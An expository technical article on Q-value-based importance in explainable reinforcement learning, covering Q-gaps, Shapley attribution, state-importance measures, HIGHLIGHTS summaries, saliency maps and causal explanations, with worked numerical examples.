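# Q-value-based importance: explaining why a reinforcement-learning agent prefers one action to another

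## What Q-values say about a choice between actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many of these agents use Q-values, which are estimates of how much reward will follow, now and later, if the agent takes a particular action in its present situation. Q-value-based importance is a loose family of methods that use these estimates to explain how much an agent's decision mattered and which features of the situation, kinds of reward or past events led to it.

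When an agent at a fork goes left instead of right, the simplest explanation is that its Q-value for left was higher. For many agents this describes the mechanism correctly, since the program compared two numbers and took the larger, but it explains little. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) gives the example of a car that swerves in a racing game. The swerve may have brought the car closer to the goal or avoided a crash, and the Q-value doesn't show which because it is a single total. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) likewise argues that showing someone the predicted values of actions A and B gives them little insight into why the agent prefers one.

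Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove this with a small example in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* Their agent starts at a fork, and each branch leads to a second fork where one turn gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. The starting point has a value of 2 and both first moves have a Q-value of 2, so these values can't show which of the two best routes the agent will follow. The proof needs an exact tie between routes, which is probably uncommon in practice, but Q-values also lose information without a tie because very different futures can add up to the same number.

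### The quantities

At each step the agent observes a state s, which consists of features such as position or speed. It takes an action a, receives a reward (one number) and arrives in a new state. The return G is the sum of all the rewards from that step on, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

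A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, and a random policy gives each action a probability π(a|s). The two central quantities are then averages of the return:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s, a, \text{then follow } \pi], \qquad V(s) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, Q(s,b)$$

Q(s,a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. The state value V(s) is the expected return when the policy chooses the current action too. The advantage of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), or how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that state. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement-learning agents, instead uses "advantage" for the return the agent received in a single run minus V(s). Over many runs that start with the same state and action, this averages to Q(s,a)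 − V(s). The Q-gap between actions a and b is Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

Suppose that at the fork, going right pays 5 at once and ends the episode, while going left pays nothing for two steps and then 10, with γ = 0.9. Then Q(left) = 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and Q(right) = 5, so the Q-gap is 3.1. If the policy goes left 80% of the time, V = 0.8 × 8.1 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.48, so the advantage of left is +0.62 and that of right is −2.48. The difference between the two advantages is also 3.1, because V cancels. A single advantage, however, depends on how often the policy takes each action. If the policy always goes left, the advantage of left drops to zero, although the Q-gap is still 3.1.

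All of this defines true Q-values, and an agent rarely has those. It has estimates. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, corrects its estimate after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here s′ is the next state and α is a step size. If the current estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 10, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, then the bracket equals 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 5 and the new estimate is 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5. The 10 is itself an estimate, so an error in one state can spread to others. Because the update uses the maximum Q-value in the next state, the rule estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy, even while the agent makes random moves to explore.

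If the agent keeps a table with an entry for every state-action pair, and keeps visiting every pair under suitable step sizes, its estimates converge to the true Q-values of the optimal policy. Lin and colleagues point out that there is no such general guarantee when a neural network replaces the table. They write Q̂ for the learned function and Q* for the optimal one, and they set out to explain why Q̂(s,a) is larger than Q̂(s,b). That seems the right target for a question about the agent's preference, since the agent acts on its estimates whether or not they are correct, but it leaves open whether a is actually the better action.

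### From Q-values to actions

How much a Q-gap has to do with the choice depends on how the agent works.

The simplest case is the deep Q-network, or DQN. This is a neural network that takes in the state and puts out one Q-value per action. The standard agent then takes the action with the highest value, as *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out. This is the greedy policy. The sign of the Q-gap settles the matter and its size is irrelevant: a gap of 0.01 and a gap of 100 produce the same move. (During training such agents usually mix in some random actions, and for those the Q-values offer no explanation at all.)

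Other agents draw their actions at random from a softmax over the Q-values, which gives better actions a higher probability:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. With only two actions, the formula reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−gap/τ)), so now the size of the gap matters. At the fork, where the gap is 3.1, the agent goes left with a probability of 96% when τ = 1 and 58% when τ = 10. Both kinds of policy depend only on differences between Q-values, so adding 1,000 to both Q-values would change neither these probabilities nor the greedy agent's action.

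In an actor-critic agent, Q-values are less directly tied to the choice of action. The actor chooses the actions, while the critic estimates value, mainly to guide the actor's training. Some critics do not estimate Q-values at all. The A3C algorithm, which Saulières (2026) lists among the standard ones in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, learns a policy and a state-value function, V(s), and a Q-gap cannot be computed from V(s) alone. *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) pairs a learning agent with a baseline controller. One of its rules compares the critic's Q-values for the agent's action and the controller's action and executes the action with the higher value, but the paper uses a different rule for architectures without a Q-value.

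Even when the critic estimates Q-values, the gap between two actions' Q-values describes the critic, and the actor can still take the action with the lower value. This distinction is easy to miss in more elaborate designs. *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent with an actor, a value critic and an advantage critic. The method computes the importance of each state feature from the value critic, then uses the results to weight the actor's training. These scores show how features affect the value estimate. They influence what the actor learns, but they don't describe how the trained actor uses features to choose actions.

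### What to explain, what to credit, what to compare with

To make "Why left?" precise enough to compute an answer, we still have to decide which number to explain and what to credit for it. *BXRL* calls these the explanation target and the explanation source, after a distinction by the philosopher Carl Hempel.

The target of an explanation can be one Q-value, a Q-gap, the action (or its probability), or the return that the agent goes on to collect, and these are not interchangeable. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes, and they criticise earlier work for conflating them. A learned Q-value is one such prediction. Saulières reviews more than 250 papers and also sorts them first by target (a whole policy, a sequence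 of steps or a single action), but notes that the field has no agreed taxonomy.

Credit can go to the decision as a whole, a state feature, one component of the reward such as fuel cost, or an earlier event. *D'BEAST* (2026) takes the last approach. It traces the Q-gap between two actions of a driving agent to a particular bad experience in the training log by replaying the training without that experience and recomputing the gap.

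An explanation also depends on what the action is compared with. Research on human explanation finds that good explanations are contrastive, meaning that they say why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil). When explaining a choice between two actions, the obvious foil is the other action. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) allows a wider range of foils, from the second-best action to an entirely different policy. When an explanation credits a feature, the foil is a different value of that feature, or a situation in which the agent does not know its value. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, use a slightly different value and ask how the action, or its Q-value, would have changed. A different foil can change the answer completely. The racing car may have swerved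 left rather than right because the goal was on the left, and left rather than straight on because of the obstacle.

| Work | What it explains | What gets credit | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juozapaitis and colleagues | Q-gap | Reward components | Another action |
| Lin and colleagues | Q-gap | Predicted consequences, such as energy use | The less preferred action |
| Wang and colleagues | The action, or its Q-value | Present and past features, past actions | The same situation with one of them altered |
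| Beechey and colleagues | Action probability, return or predicted return | State features | Not knowing the feature |
| *D'BEAST* | Q-gap | An event in the training log | Training without the event |

### Attribution and the Shapley value

Attribution means dividing responsibility for a number among the inputs that produced it. The simplest method, perturbation, changes one feature while holding the rest fixed and records how much the output changes. Gradient methods do much the same with derivatives. Perturbation takes little compute and is easy to understand, but it works poorly when features can substitute for one another.

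Beechey and colleagues give an example from politics that illustrates the problem, although they use it for another purpose. A parliament has 100 seats. Parties A and B hold 49 each, party C holds 2, and a motion needs a simple majority. All three parties vote for a motion and it passes. Removing A or B would leave 51 votes, and removing C would leave 98, so the motion would still pass whichever party was removed. A one-at-a-time test therefore wrongly gives all three an importance of zero, even though their votes passed the motion.

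The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation, deals with this by looking at groups of every size. Let F be the set of players and f(C) the payoff that a group C achieves by itself. The Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i(f) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(f(C \cup \{i\}) - f(C)\big)$$

The bracketed term is what player i adds by joining group C. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of C come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what i adds on joining, taken over every possible order of the players. In the parliament, the second party to join always gives the motion its majority. Each party, including the one with 2 seats, comes second in two of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3.

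Two properties matter most for Q-values. Efficiency means that the shares φ_i sum to f(F) − f(∅). Linearity means that a feature's share of a weighted sum of two games is the same weighted sum of its shares in each game, φ_i(k·f + m·g) = k·φ_i(f) + m·φ_i(g). With k = 1 and m = −1, linearity implies that a feature's share of a Q-gap is its share of one Q-value minus its share of the other.

The last two conditions are symmetry (players who always add the same amount get the same share) and nullity (a player who never adds anything gets zero). The Shapley value is the only division that satisfies all four. Beechey and colleagues say that nullity follows from the other three. This looks like a mistake, because splitting the total equally among all players satisfies those three but still gives a share to a player who adds nothing.

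When this is applied to an agent, the players are the features, and f(C) is, for example, the Q-value when only the features in C are known. But a Q-function needs a complete state, so the missing features have to be filled in somehow. The conditional approach averages over states that are consistent with the known features, while the marginal approach draws the missing values without regard to the known ones. Suppose a function simply returns X1, and X2 is correlated with X1. The conditional approach gives X2 some credit, because knowing X2 helps to predict the output. The marginal approach gives X2 no credit, but it sometimes evaluates the function on combinations of features that could never occur. Beechey and colleagues mostly use the conditional approach for that reason, and they stress that users have to know which approach produced the numbers.

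### The two-feature example

An appendix by Wang and colleagues contains a decision small enough to work through by hand. The state has two features, S1 and S2, each between −1 and 1. The agent acts once, receives its reward, and the episode ends. The reward is

$$R = 100 \cdot S_2 + a \cdot S_1$$

In the original the action a can be any number from −1 to 1. The best policy only ever uses the two ends of that range, −1 when S1 is negative and +1 otherwise, so nothing of interest disappears if the agent has just those two actions. Let S1 = 0.5 and S2 = 0.4. With a single step there is no future to discount, and the Q-value is the reward itself:

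- Q(+1) = 100 × 0.4 + 0.5 = 40.5
- Q(−1) = 100 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 39.5

The Q-gap is 1.0 and a greedy agent takes +1. Of the 40.5, S2 supplies 40 and S1 supplies 0.5, so nearly 99% of the value comes from S2. Yet S2 has no part in the choice. It adds the same 40 to both actions and drops out of the difference, which is 2·S1 in every state. Flipping the sign of each feature in turn makes this plain:

| S1 | S2 | Q(+1) | Q(−1) | Q-gap, Q(+1) − Q(−1) | Greedy action |
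|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 40.5 | 39.5 | 1.0 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −39.5 | −40.5 | 1.0 | +1 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 39.5 | 40.5 | −1.0 | −1 |

Flipping S2 lowers the agent's reward by 80 points but doesn't change its action. When S1 is flipped, the agent loses no reward as long as it switches to the other action. A softmax agent with τ = 1 follows the same pattern, taking +1 with probability 73% in the first two rows and 27% in the last.

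## How much a decision matters: the spread of Q-values in a state

The Q-gap of 1.0 in the two-feature example is what the agent would lose by taking the wrong action. State importance expresses this kind of cost as a single number. It gives credit to the decision as a whole, and its main use is to find the few decisions that mattered among thousands of recorded ones. The standard version is the difference between the highest and the lowest Q-value in a state:

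$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If every action has the same Q-value, I(s) is zero, however high or low that value is. For example, a car that will crash whatever the driver does is in a terrible state, but the state's importance is zero.

Clouse (1996), in *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, used the spread as a rough sign of a learner's confidence. The learner asks a teacher for advice when its confidence is low. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, credit him with the measure but compute it from the Q-values of a fully trained teacher. When a beginner's Q-values are nearly equal, the choice may not matter, or the beginner may not have learned yet that it does. The second explanation is much less likely with a well-trained teacher.

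### Four ways to measure the spread

Max minus min leaves out the Q-values between the two extremes, which matters when a state has three or more actions. For example, in a "cliff state" with Q-values of 10, 9.9 and −50, two actions are almost equally good and the third is a disaster. In a "prize state" with Q-values of 10, 5 and 5, one action is clearly the best and none is disastrous.

| Measure | Cliff state (10, 9.9, −50) | Prize state (10, 5, 5) | Question it answers |
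|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst | 60 | 5 | How much could the worst choice cost? |
| Best minus second best | 0.1 | 5 | How much does it cost to miss the best action narrowly? |
| Best minus mean | 20.0 | 3.3 | How much does one random choice cost on average? |
| Variance across actions | 798.7 | 5.6 | How widely do the Q-values scatter? |

Max minus min scores the cliff state twelve times as high as the prize state, although the cliff state's two best actions are nearly tied. Whether that is a fault depends on what the measure is for. Someone supervising a beginner should worry about the action valued at −50. But if the goal is to explain why a trained agent took the best action rather than the second best, only best minus second best shows that the choice hardly mattered. When there are only two actions, all four measures rank states in the same order because they depend only on the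 size of the gap between the two Q-values.

Variance can also be the same for a state with one bad action and a state with one good action. For example, Q-values of 10, 10 and −50 have the same variance (800) and the same max minus min (60) as Q-values of 10, −50 and −50. Best minus mean is 20 in the first state and 40 in the second, because a random choice goes wrong twice as often in the second.

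Max minus min also depends on which actions are available. Adding one absurd action can raise it in every state without changing anything the agent does. In *HIGHLIGHTS*, a paper on video summaries of agents, Amir and Amir (2018) use max minus min but acknowledge that it may make little sense when there are many actions, since agents will never consider the worst one. They suggest variance or regret as alternatives. The lowest Q-value is also often the least reliable, because a trained agent rarely tries its worst action.

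### Spending a budget of advice

Torrey and Taylor wanted a trained agent to teach a beginner with a limited amount of advice. The teacher watches the student and can tell it the right action in only n states. They compared four ways to spend this budget:

- Early advising uses it on the first n states.
- Importance advising saves it for states where I(s) reaches a threshold t.
- Mistake correcting also requires that the student has announced a wrong move.
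- Predictive advising works without announcements. The teacher trains a classifier on the student's past moves and uses it to guess the next one.

In Pac-Man, the budget was 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and the students trained for 1,000 games. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the budget was 100. Torrey and Taylor averaged each learning curve over at least 30 runs and compared the areas under the curves.

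When the Pac-Man teacher and student used the same algorithm and features, importance advising was slightly but significantly better than early advising with both feature sets tested. With the set that allows higher scores, early advising was no better than no advice, so it mattered which states the teacher chose. Importance advising and early advising differed significantly in eight of the ten teacher-student pairings across the two tasks. Mistake correcting did better still in Pac-Man, which makes sense because advice is wasted on a student who was about to make the right move, even in an important state.

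The comparison somewhat favors importance advising, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the most effective one for each pairing, while early advising had nothing to tune. A threshold of zero turns importance advising into early advising, so with a low enough threshold it could hardly do worse. The best thresholds ranged from 20 to 250 in Pac-Man and from 120 to 180 in Mountain Car, even though each task's rewards stayed the same, so an importance of 100 has no fixed meaning even within one task.

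These methods also require the teacher to monitor the student constantly. Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) point out in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* that this is a burden for human teachers, and they study ways to identify when a student can benefit from advice.

### Choosing what to show people

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm uses state importance to make short videos of an agent for people who have to judge it. It runs the agent through 50 games and computes I(s) at every step. The summary holds up to five clips of 40 steps, each built around one important state. When the algorithm finds a state more important than the least important one in the summary, it replaces the clip of that least important state with a clip of the new one. After adding a clip, it skips the next 50 states so that the clips don't overlap.

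Amir and Amir tested this with three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Forty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched summaries of two agents at a time, without seeing the scores, and picked the one they wanted to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. The odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the agent's play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips.

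The first of these ratios is probably high largely because the baseline was bad. The opening clips misled participants about the easiest pair, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. Random clips are a fairer baseline, and the advantage over them was significant only for the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of training. A second experiment with 48 people strengthened the result, with an odds ratio of 3.1 and a significant advantage for all three pairs.

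The second experiment also tested a fix for repetitive summaries. The most important moments in a game can look alike, so a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised the odds of a correct choice by a factor of 4.2 for the hardest pair, the agents with 200 and 400 games of training, but made no significant difference for the other pairs. In both experiments, people's confidence poorly predicted whether they were right.

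These studies are good evidence that showing consequential moments works better than showing random ones. They don't show whether max minus min is the best way to find such moments, because neither experiment included another importance measure. The measure also relies on the agent's own Q-values, so if a badly trained agent misjudges which moments matter, its summary will show the wrong ones.

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) call a state critical if its highest Q-value exceeds the mean over actions by more than a threshold. They then show people how the agent acts in its critical states. If a self-driving car's Q-values make stopping at an empty crosswalk critical, or don't make stopping at a red light critical, a passenger has reason to think that the car has learned something wrong about driving.

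Their first study, with 72 people, used the game Pong and sets of critical states assembled by hand. Trust fell sharply when a set showed the agent making a wrong move. It did not fall significantly when a set included a state that wasn't critical or left out one that was. People therefore reacted much more to wrong moves than to errors about which states were critical, which somewhat weakens the case for the method.

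The main study had 60 participants and used two highway-driving policies, a better one trained for 10,000 iterations and a worse one trained for 3,000. Their crash rates were close, at one per 700 timesteps for the better policy and one per 640 for the worse, but the worse policy failed in some simple situations. Huang and colleagues took the most critical 10% of 10,000 timesteps, grouped them into ten clusters of similar states and showed one group of participants the most critical state from each cluster. A second group saw a minute of driving, and a third saw randomly chosen states. Everyone then rated how likely they were to take control in a series of traffic scenes.

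People who had seen the critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). The other two groups showed no significant difference. Self-rated trust differed in the same direction, but not significantly. People who had seen the critical states were also less inclined than the other groups to take control from either policy. The critical states helped people tell the policies apart, but seem to have raised trust in the worse one as well.

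### Important states and goals

In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) object that states with a large Q-spread are not necessarily good examples of states to aim for. Their method identifies intermediate goals, which are states on many of the agent's likely paths from one region to another. In a grid of four connected rooms, it selects the doorways.

Max minus min could miss doorways. Suppose the agent loses one point for every step in the grid. A step in the wrong direction then loses it two extra points, one for the step itself and one for the step back. I(s) is therefore 2 both in a doorway and in the middle of a room, so the doorway doesn't stand out.

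The objection is correct, but Torrey and Taylor adopted the measure for a different purpose, which was to find choices with large consequences. A doorway can be a useful landmark even if little can go wrong there. Luss and colleagues accept that the measure can select trajectories that give people an idea of what a policy is doing. In their user study, 32 people guessed whether a Pac-Man agent was trying to eat food or hunt the ghost, and they did better with intermediate goals than with a visualised decision tree (p = 0.01). Luss and colleagues left out methods like HIGHLIGHTS because those need estimates of Q-values, so we don't know how well importance-based clips would have done on this task.

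Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, try to bring goals into the measure itself. They rank whole trajectories by an average over their steps:

$$I_\tau = \frac{1}{|\tau|} \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \Delta Q(s) \times R(s,a)$$

ΔQ(s) is the largest Q-value in state s minus the smallest, and R is a factor (not a reward) meant to measure how strongly the agent is heading for its goal. Several versions of R were tried, including one based on entropy. The preferred version was |V(s)/V(s_final)|, the absolute value of the ratio between the state's value and the goal state's value.

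Clifford and colleagues tested the ranking on good and bad trajectories collected throughout training. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the top five trajectories by ΔQ alone had an average reward of 117 and ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. The top five by the new metric had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps on average. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-link arm up to a target height, the difference was tiny (68.8 steps against 70.0). They also took the best trajectory under each metric and forced the agent to deviate from it at each step. Every deviation from the new metric's choice lowered the reward in LunarLander and lengthened the path in Acrobot, whereas some deviations from the ΔQ choice improved the result.

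This shows that the new metric is better at finding successful trajectories, as expected, since weighting by V(s) should favour trajectories with higher returns. Every metric in the comparison includes ΔQ, so the results don't show whether the Q-spread adds anything beyond V alone. The formula also gives odd results in Acrobot, where each step has a reward of −1. Values there are negative and approach zero near the goal, so the ratio as written gives more weight to states that are further away. A trajectory with many near-failures may be a poor example of success but still contain the decisions that most need an explanation.

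### Entropy as a cheap substitute

Some agents have no Q-values to compare. A language-model agent that searches the web chooses among an unlimited number of possible queries, and estimating the outcome of even a few takes a lot of computation. For such agents, *CARL* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a state's criticality as the standard deviation of the final reward when the agent resamples its action in that state and then continues without further randomness. This is close to the variance measure above, but it weights each action by how likely the agent is to take it.

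Shen and colleagues estimated criticality directly for 294 states from 70 question-answering tasks. In more than half of them, redrawing the action had almost no effect on the outcome. In about 10% the standard deviation was above 0.4. Because this procedure is too expensive to repeat during training, they use the entropy of the policy as a proxy:

$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

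Entropy is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. With language-model actions, the entropy sum has too many terms to compute, so they estimate it from sampled actions and adjust for action length. Highly critical states had higher entropy (p = 0.002). The effect size they report means a random high-criticality state has higher entropy than a random low-criticality one about 71% of the time, so entropy is an informative but far from exact proxy for criticality.

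The training method CARL makes extra attempts from high-entropy states and learns only from actions in states where it has tried several. GRPO, a common training method, gives every step in an attempt the same credit. With a 4-billion-parameter model and a limit of 32 actions, CARL averaged 59.2 and GRPO 57.4 on F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. CARL used 72% fewer actions in its updates but somewhat more to collect the data. In a separate test with a limit of ten actions, choosing the states for extra attempts at random lowered CARL's score from 58.4 to 56.2, which suggests that entropy helps to find states worth exploring.

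Huang and colleagues also offer an entropy rule for critical states, but theirs selects states with low entropy instead of high. In the cliff state, a softmax agent with τ = 1 splits its choices 52% to 48% between the two good actions and almost never takes the third. The entropy is 0.69, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three actions. In the prize state, the agent takes the best action 98.7% of the time and the entropy is 0.08. The low-entropy rule therefore ranks the prize state above the cliff state, and the high-entropy rule does the reverse.

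Max minus min would agree with the high-entropy rule here, but only by coincidence. The entropy of the cliff state comes from the near-tie between the two best actions and would be the same if the third action were worth −5,000. The high-entropy rule also doesn't match Shen and colleagues' own definition of criticality in this case. If we treat the Q-values as final outcomes, the standard deviation is 0.05 in the cliff state and 0.57 in the prize state.

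Both rules can still make sense for the agents they come from. Huang and colleagues trained their agents with a bonus for acting randomly, so the agents learn to do so where the action has little effect on the return, and randomness is a sign that the choice doesn't matter. A language model may instead be uncertain because several search queries look plausible and it hasn't learned which one will lead to the answer. Then the choice can matter a great deal. Neither interpretation automatically applies to other agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce policies that are almost deterministic everywhere, and the low-entropy rule would mark every state as critical. Even with their own agents, Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can raise its entropy without really varying its behaviour.

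The disagreement is most serious when an agent is confident and the stakes are high. A well-trained car always brakes for a pedestrian. The Q-gap between braking and driving on is very large, but entropy and criticality, as Shen and colleagues define it, are both close to zero because the car never samples the alternative. Those low values are reasonable for training, since the car has little left to learn in that state. But an explanation of the car's behaviour that left out braking for the pedestrian would omit the decision people care about most.

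A Q-spread does show that the decision matters, but it doesn't explain why. The 60-point spread in the cliff state could come from a crash, an empty tank or a very long detour, or from the agent misjudging the third action. In the two-feature example, the I(s) value of 1.0 doesn't show that the difference comes entirely from S1.

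## How much a state feature matters to one Q-value

Most methods for finding which features a value depends on perturb the features. The results depend heavily on whether other features change along with the perturbed one and whether the agent can respond with a different action.

### Blurring a patch, removing an object

Agents that play video games often take raw pixels as input. Researchers explain such agents with saliency maps, heat maps over the image that mark the regions that most influence the network's output. Saulières lists ten perturbation-based saliency methods. Four measure the effect on the state value and the policy, four measure the effect on Q-values, and one measures the effect on the advantage.

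Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, studied A3C agents, which estimate V(s) and not Q-values. Painting a grey square over part of the image would remove information, but it would also add edges that weren't there before. They blur a small patch instead:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M) + B \odot M$$

I is the current frame and B is a blurred copy of it. M is a mask that is highest at pixel (i,j) and fades with distance, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The result is blurred around (i,j) and sharp elsewhere. If the ball in Pong is at that spot, the agent becomes less certain where the ball is. The saliency of the patch for the value estimate is

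$$S_V(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(V(I) - V(I')\big)^2$$

where I′ stands for the same input with the current frame blurred. The saliency for the policy has the same form:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

Here π_u is the list of logits, the scores that a softmax turns into action probabilities.

The two maps often highlight different things. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the trained agent's policy map centred on the ball and paddle. Its value map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent digs a tunnel through the wall to score many points at once. The value map alone would therefore give a poor idea of what the agent uses to steer the paddle.

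Greydanus and colleagues also checked their method on a case with a known answer. They added "hint pixels" to the screen that showed an expert's most likely move, then trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents got random hints. Nobody could tell from their play which agents had been given real hints, but the saliency maps showed that those agents relied on them. This is good evidence for the policy map but weaker evidence for the value map, because the agents learned to predict moves, not rewards. In a survey of 31 students, the share who correctly picked the control agent as the more robust one rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps, although they were also watching the same clips for a second time.

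Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, work with Q-values and with whole objects. Their program finds objects by comparing parts of the screen with stored pictures. It then paints over one object o with the background colour to get a state s_o, and computes

$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

Both terms use the action a that the agent chose. The weight w_o is positive when the object raises the Q-value, as a pellet might in Ms. Pac-Man, and negative when the object lowers it. The squared measure loses this sign. Iyer and colleagues also tried the gradient of the Q-value with respect to each pixel, but the resulting maps showed only a vague region of the screen.

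A study with 40 people tested the object maps. Participants judged whether a set of maps belonged to a video clip and were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second task, they predicted Pac-Man's next move. People with object maps were right 58.0% of the time and people with screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference. The map group had less information, since the maps don't clearly show walls or what each object is, so a similar score isn't a bad result. In one clip, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to go left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards the pellets. But on average, knowing what affected the Q-value didn't help people predict the action.

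*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviews how researchers use saliency maps in reinforcement learning and finds that the explanations they draw from the maps are often subjective and impossible to falsify. It recommends using the maps to form hypotheses about an agent, then testing those hypotheses separately.

Suppose again that S1 = 0.5 and S2 = 0.4 in the two-feature example, and that removing a feature means setting it to 0. The measure by Iyer and colleagues gives S2 a score of 40.5 − 0.5 = 40 and S1 a score of 40.5 − 40 = 0.5. The value saliency of Greydanus and colleagues gives S2 a score of ½ × 40² = 800 and S1 a score of ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. Both measures rank S2 far above S1, although S2 has no influence on the choice of action. Squaring also raises the ratio between the two scores from 80 to 6,400, so brightness in a saliency map made this way isn't proportional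 to the change in value.

Policy saliency can have the same fault because it compares logits, not probabilities. If a softmax agent's logits were the two Q-values, removing S2 would lower both by 40. The action probabilities wouldn't change, but the score would be 1,600, compared with 0.25 for removing S1. An A3C agent's logits aren't Q-values, so the effect may be much smaller in practice, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

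### When features affect one another

These methods change one part of the input and hold the rest fixed, which is a problem when features depend on each other. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that waters a crop. Humidity affects how much the agent irrigates both directly and through crop weight, which the agent also takes into account. If we change humidity but hold crop weight fixed, we miss the effect through crop weight and may create a state that could never occur.

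Their solution is a structural causal model. This consists of a graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and one equation for each variable:

$$X_i = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}_i, U_i)$$

Pa_i are the variable's direct causes, or parents, and U_i is everything unobserved that also affects it. An intervention, written do(X_i = x), forces the variable X_i to take the value x. This cuts the arrows that lead into the variable and keeps the ones that lead out of it (*ReCCoVER*, 2022). Intervening on a variable is different from observing it, just as hosing down a street is no evidence that it rained, although seeing a wet street is. *ReCCoVER* applies interventions to single features of an agent's state.

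*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) had already used such models to explain agents. In its models, actions are labels on the arrows, and each variable has a separate equation for each action that influences it. This helps explain an action's effects. Wang and colleagues instead make the action a variable with arrows leading into it, so they can study its causes.

Their graph has three kinds of arrows: between features at the same step, from features to the action, and from one step to the next. They assume that someone already knows the arrows between features, from background knowledge or from an algorithm that infers them from data, and they let every state feature point to the action. They then use recorded play to learn each equation by supervised learning, under the assumption that the unobserved part is simply added on:

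$$X_i = f_i(\mathrm{Pa}_i) + U_i$$

Under this assumption, subtracting f_i(Pa_i) from X_i gives the exact value that U_i had at that moment, since X_i and its parents are in the record. To find what would have happened if one feature had been different, the method changes that feature, keeps all the recovered U values, and recomputes everything downstream, including the action.

A one-step example from their paper shows how much this can matter. The state has three features, and the relevant equations are

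$$S_2 = 2 S_1 + U_2, \qquad A = S_1 - 2 S_2^2 + 3 S_3 + U_A$$

The recorded values include S1 = 0.50 and S2 = 0.86, so U2 must have been 0.86 − 1.00 = −0.14. Raising S1 by 0.1 to 0.60 changes S2 to 1.20 − 0.14 = 1.06. The action changes by +0.10 directly and by −2 × (1.06² − 0.86²) = −0.77 through S2, for a total of −0.67. Dividing the size of this change by 0.1 gives S1 an importance of 6.7. If S2 had stayed at 0.86, the importance would have been 1.

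| Feature raised by 0.1 | Importance if other features respond | Importance if other features stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | 6.7 | 1.0 |
| S2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| S3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

S1 moves from last place to first. Recovering the noise also matters, because setting U2 to its average of zero would give a result of 7.8 for S1, which describes an average situation rather than the recorded one. The causal model can also assign importance to variables that the agent never sees. In this example, the importance of an outside variable that feeds into S3 is also 3.0.

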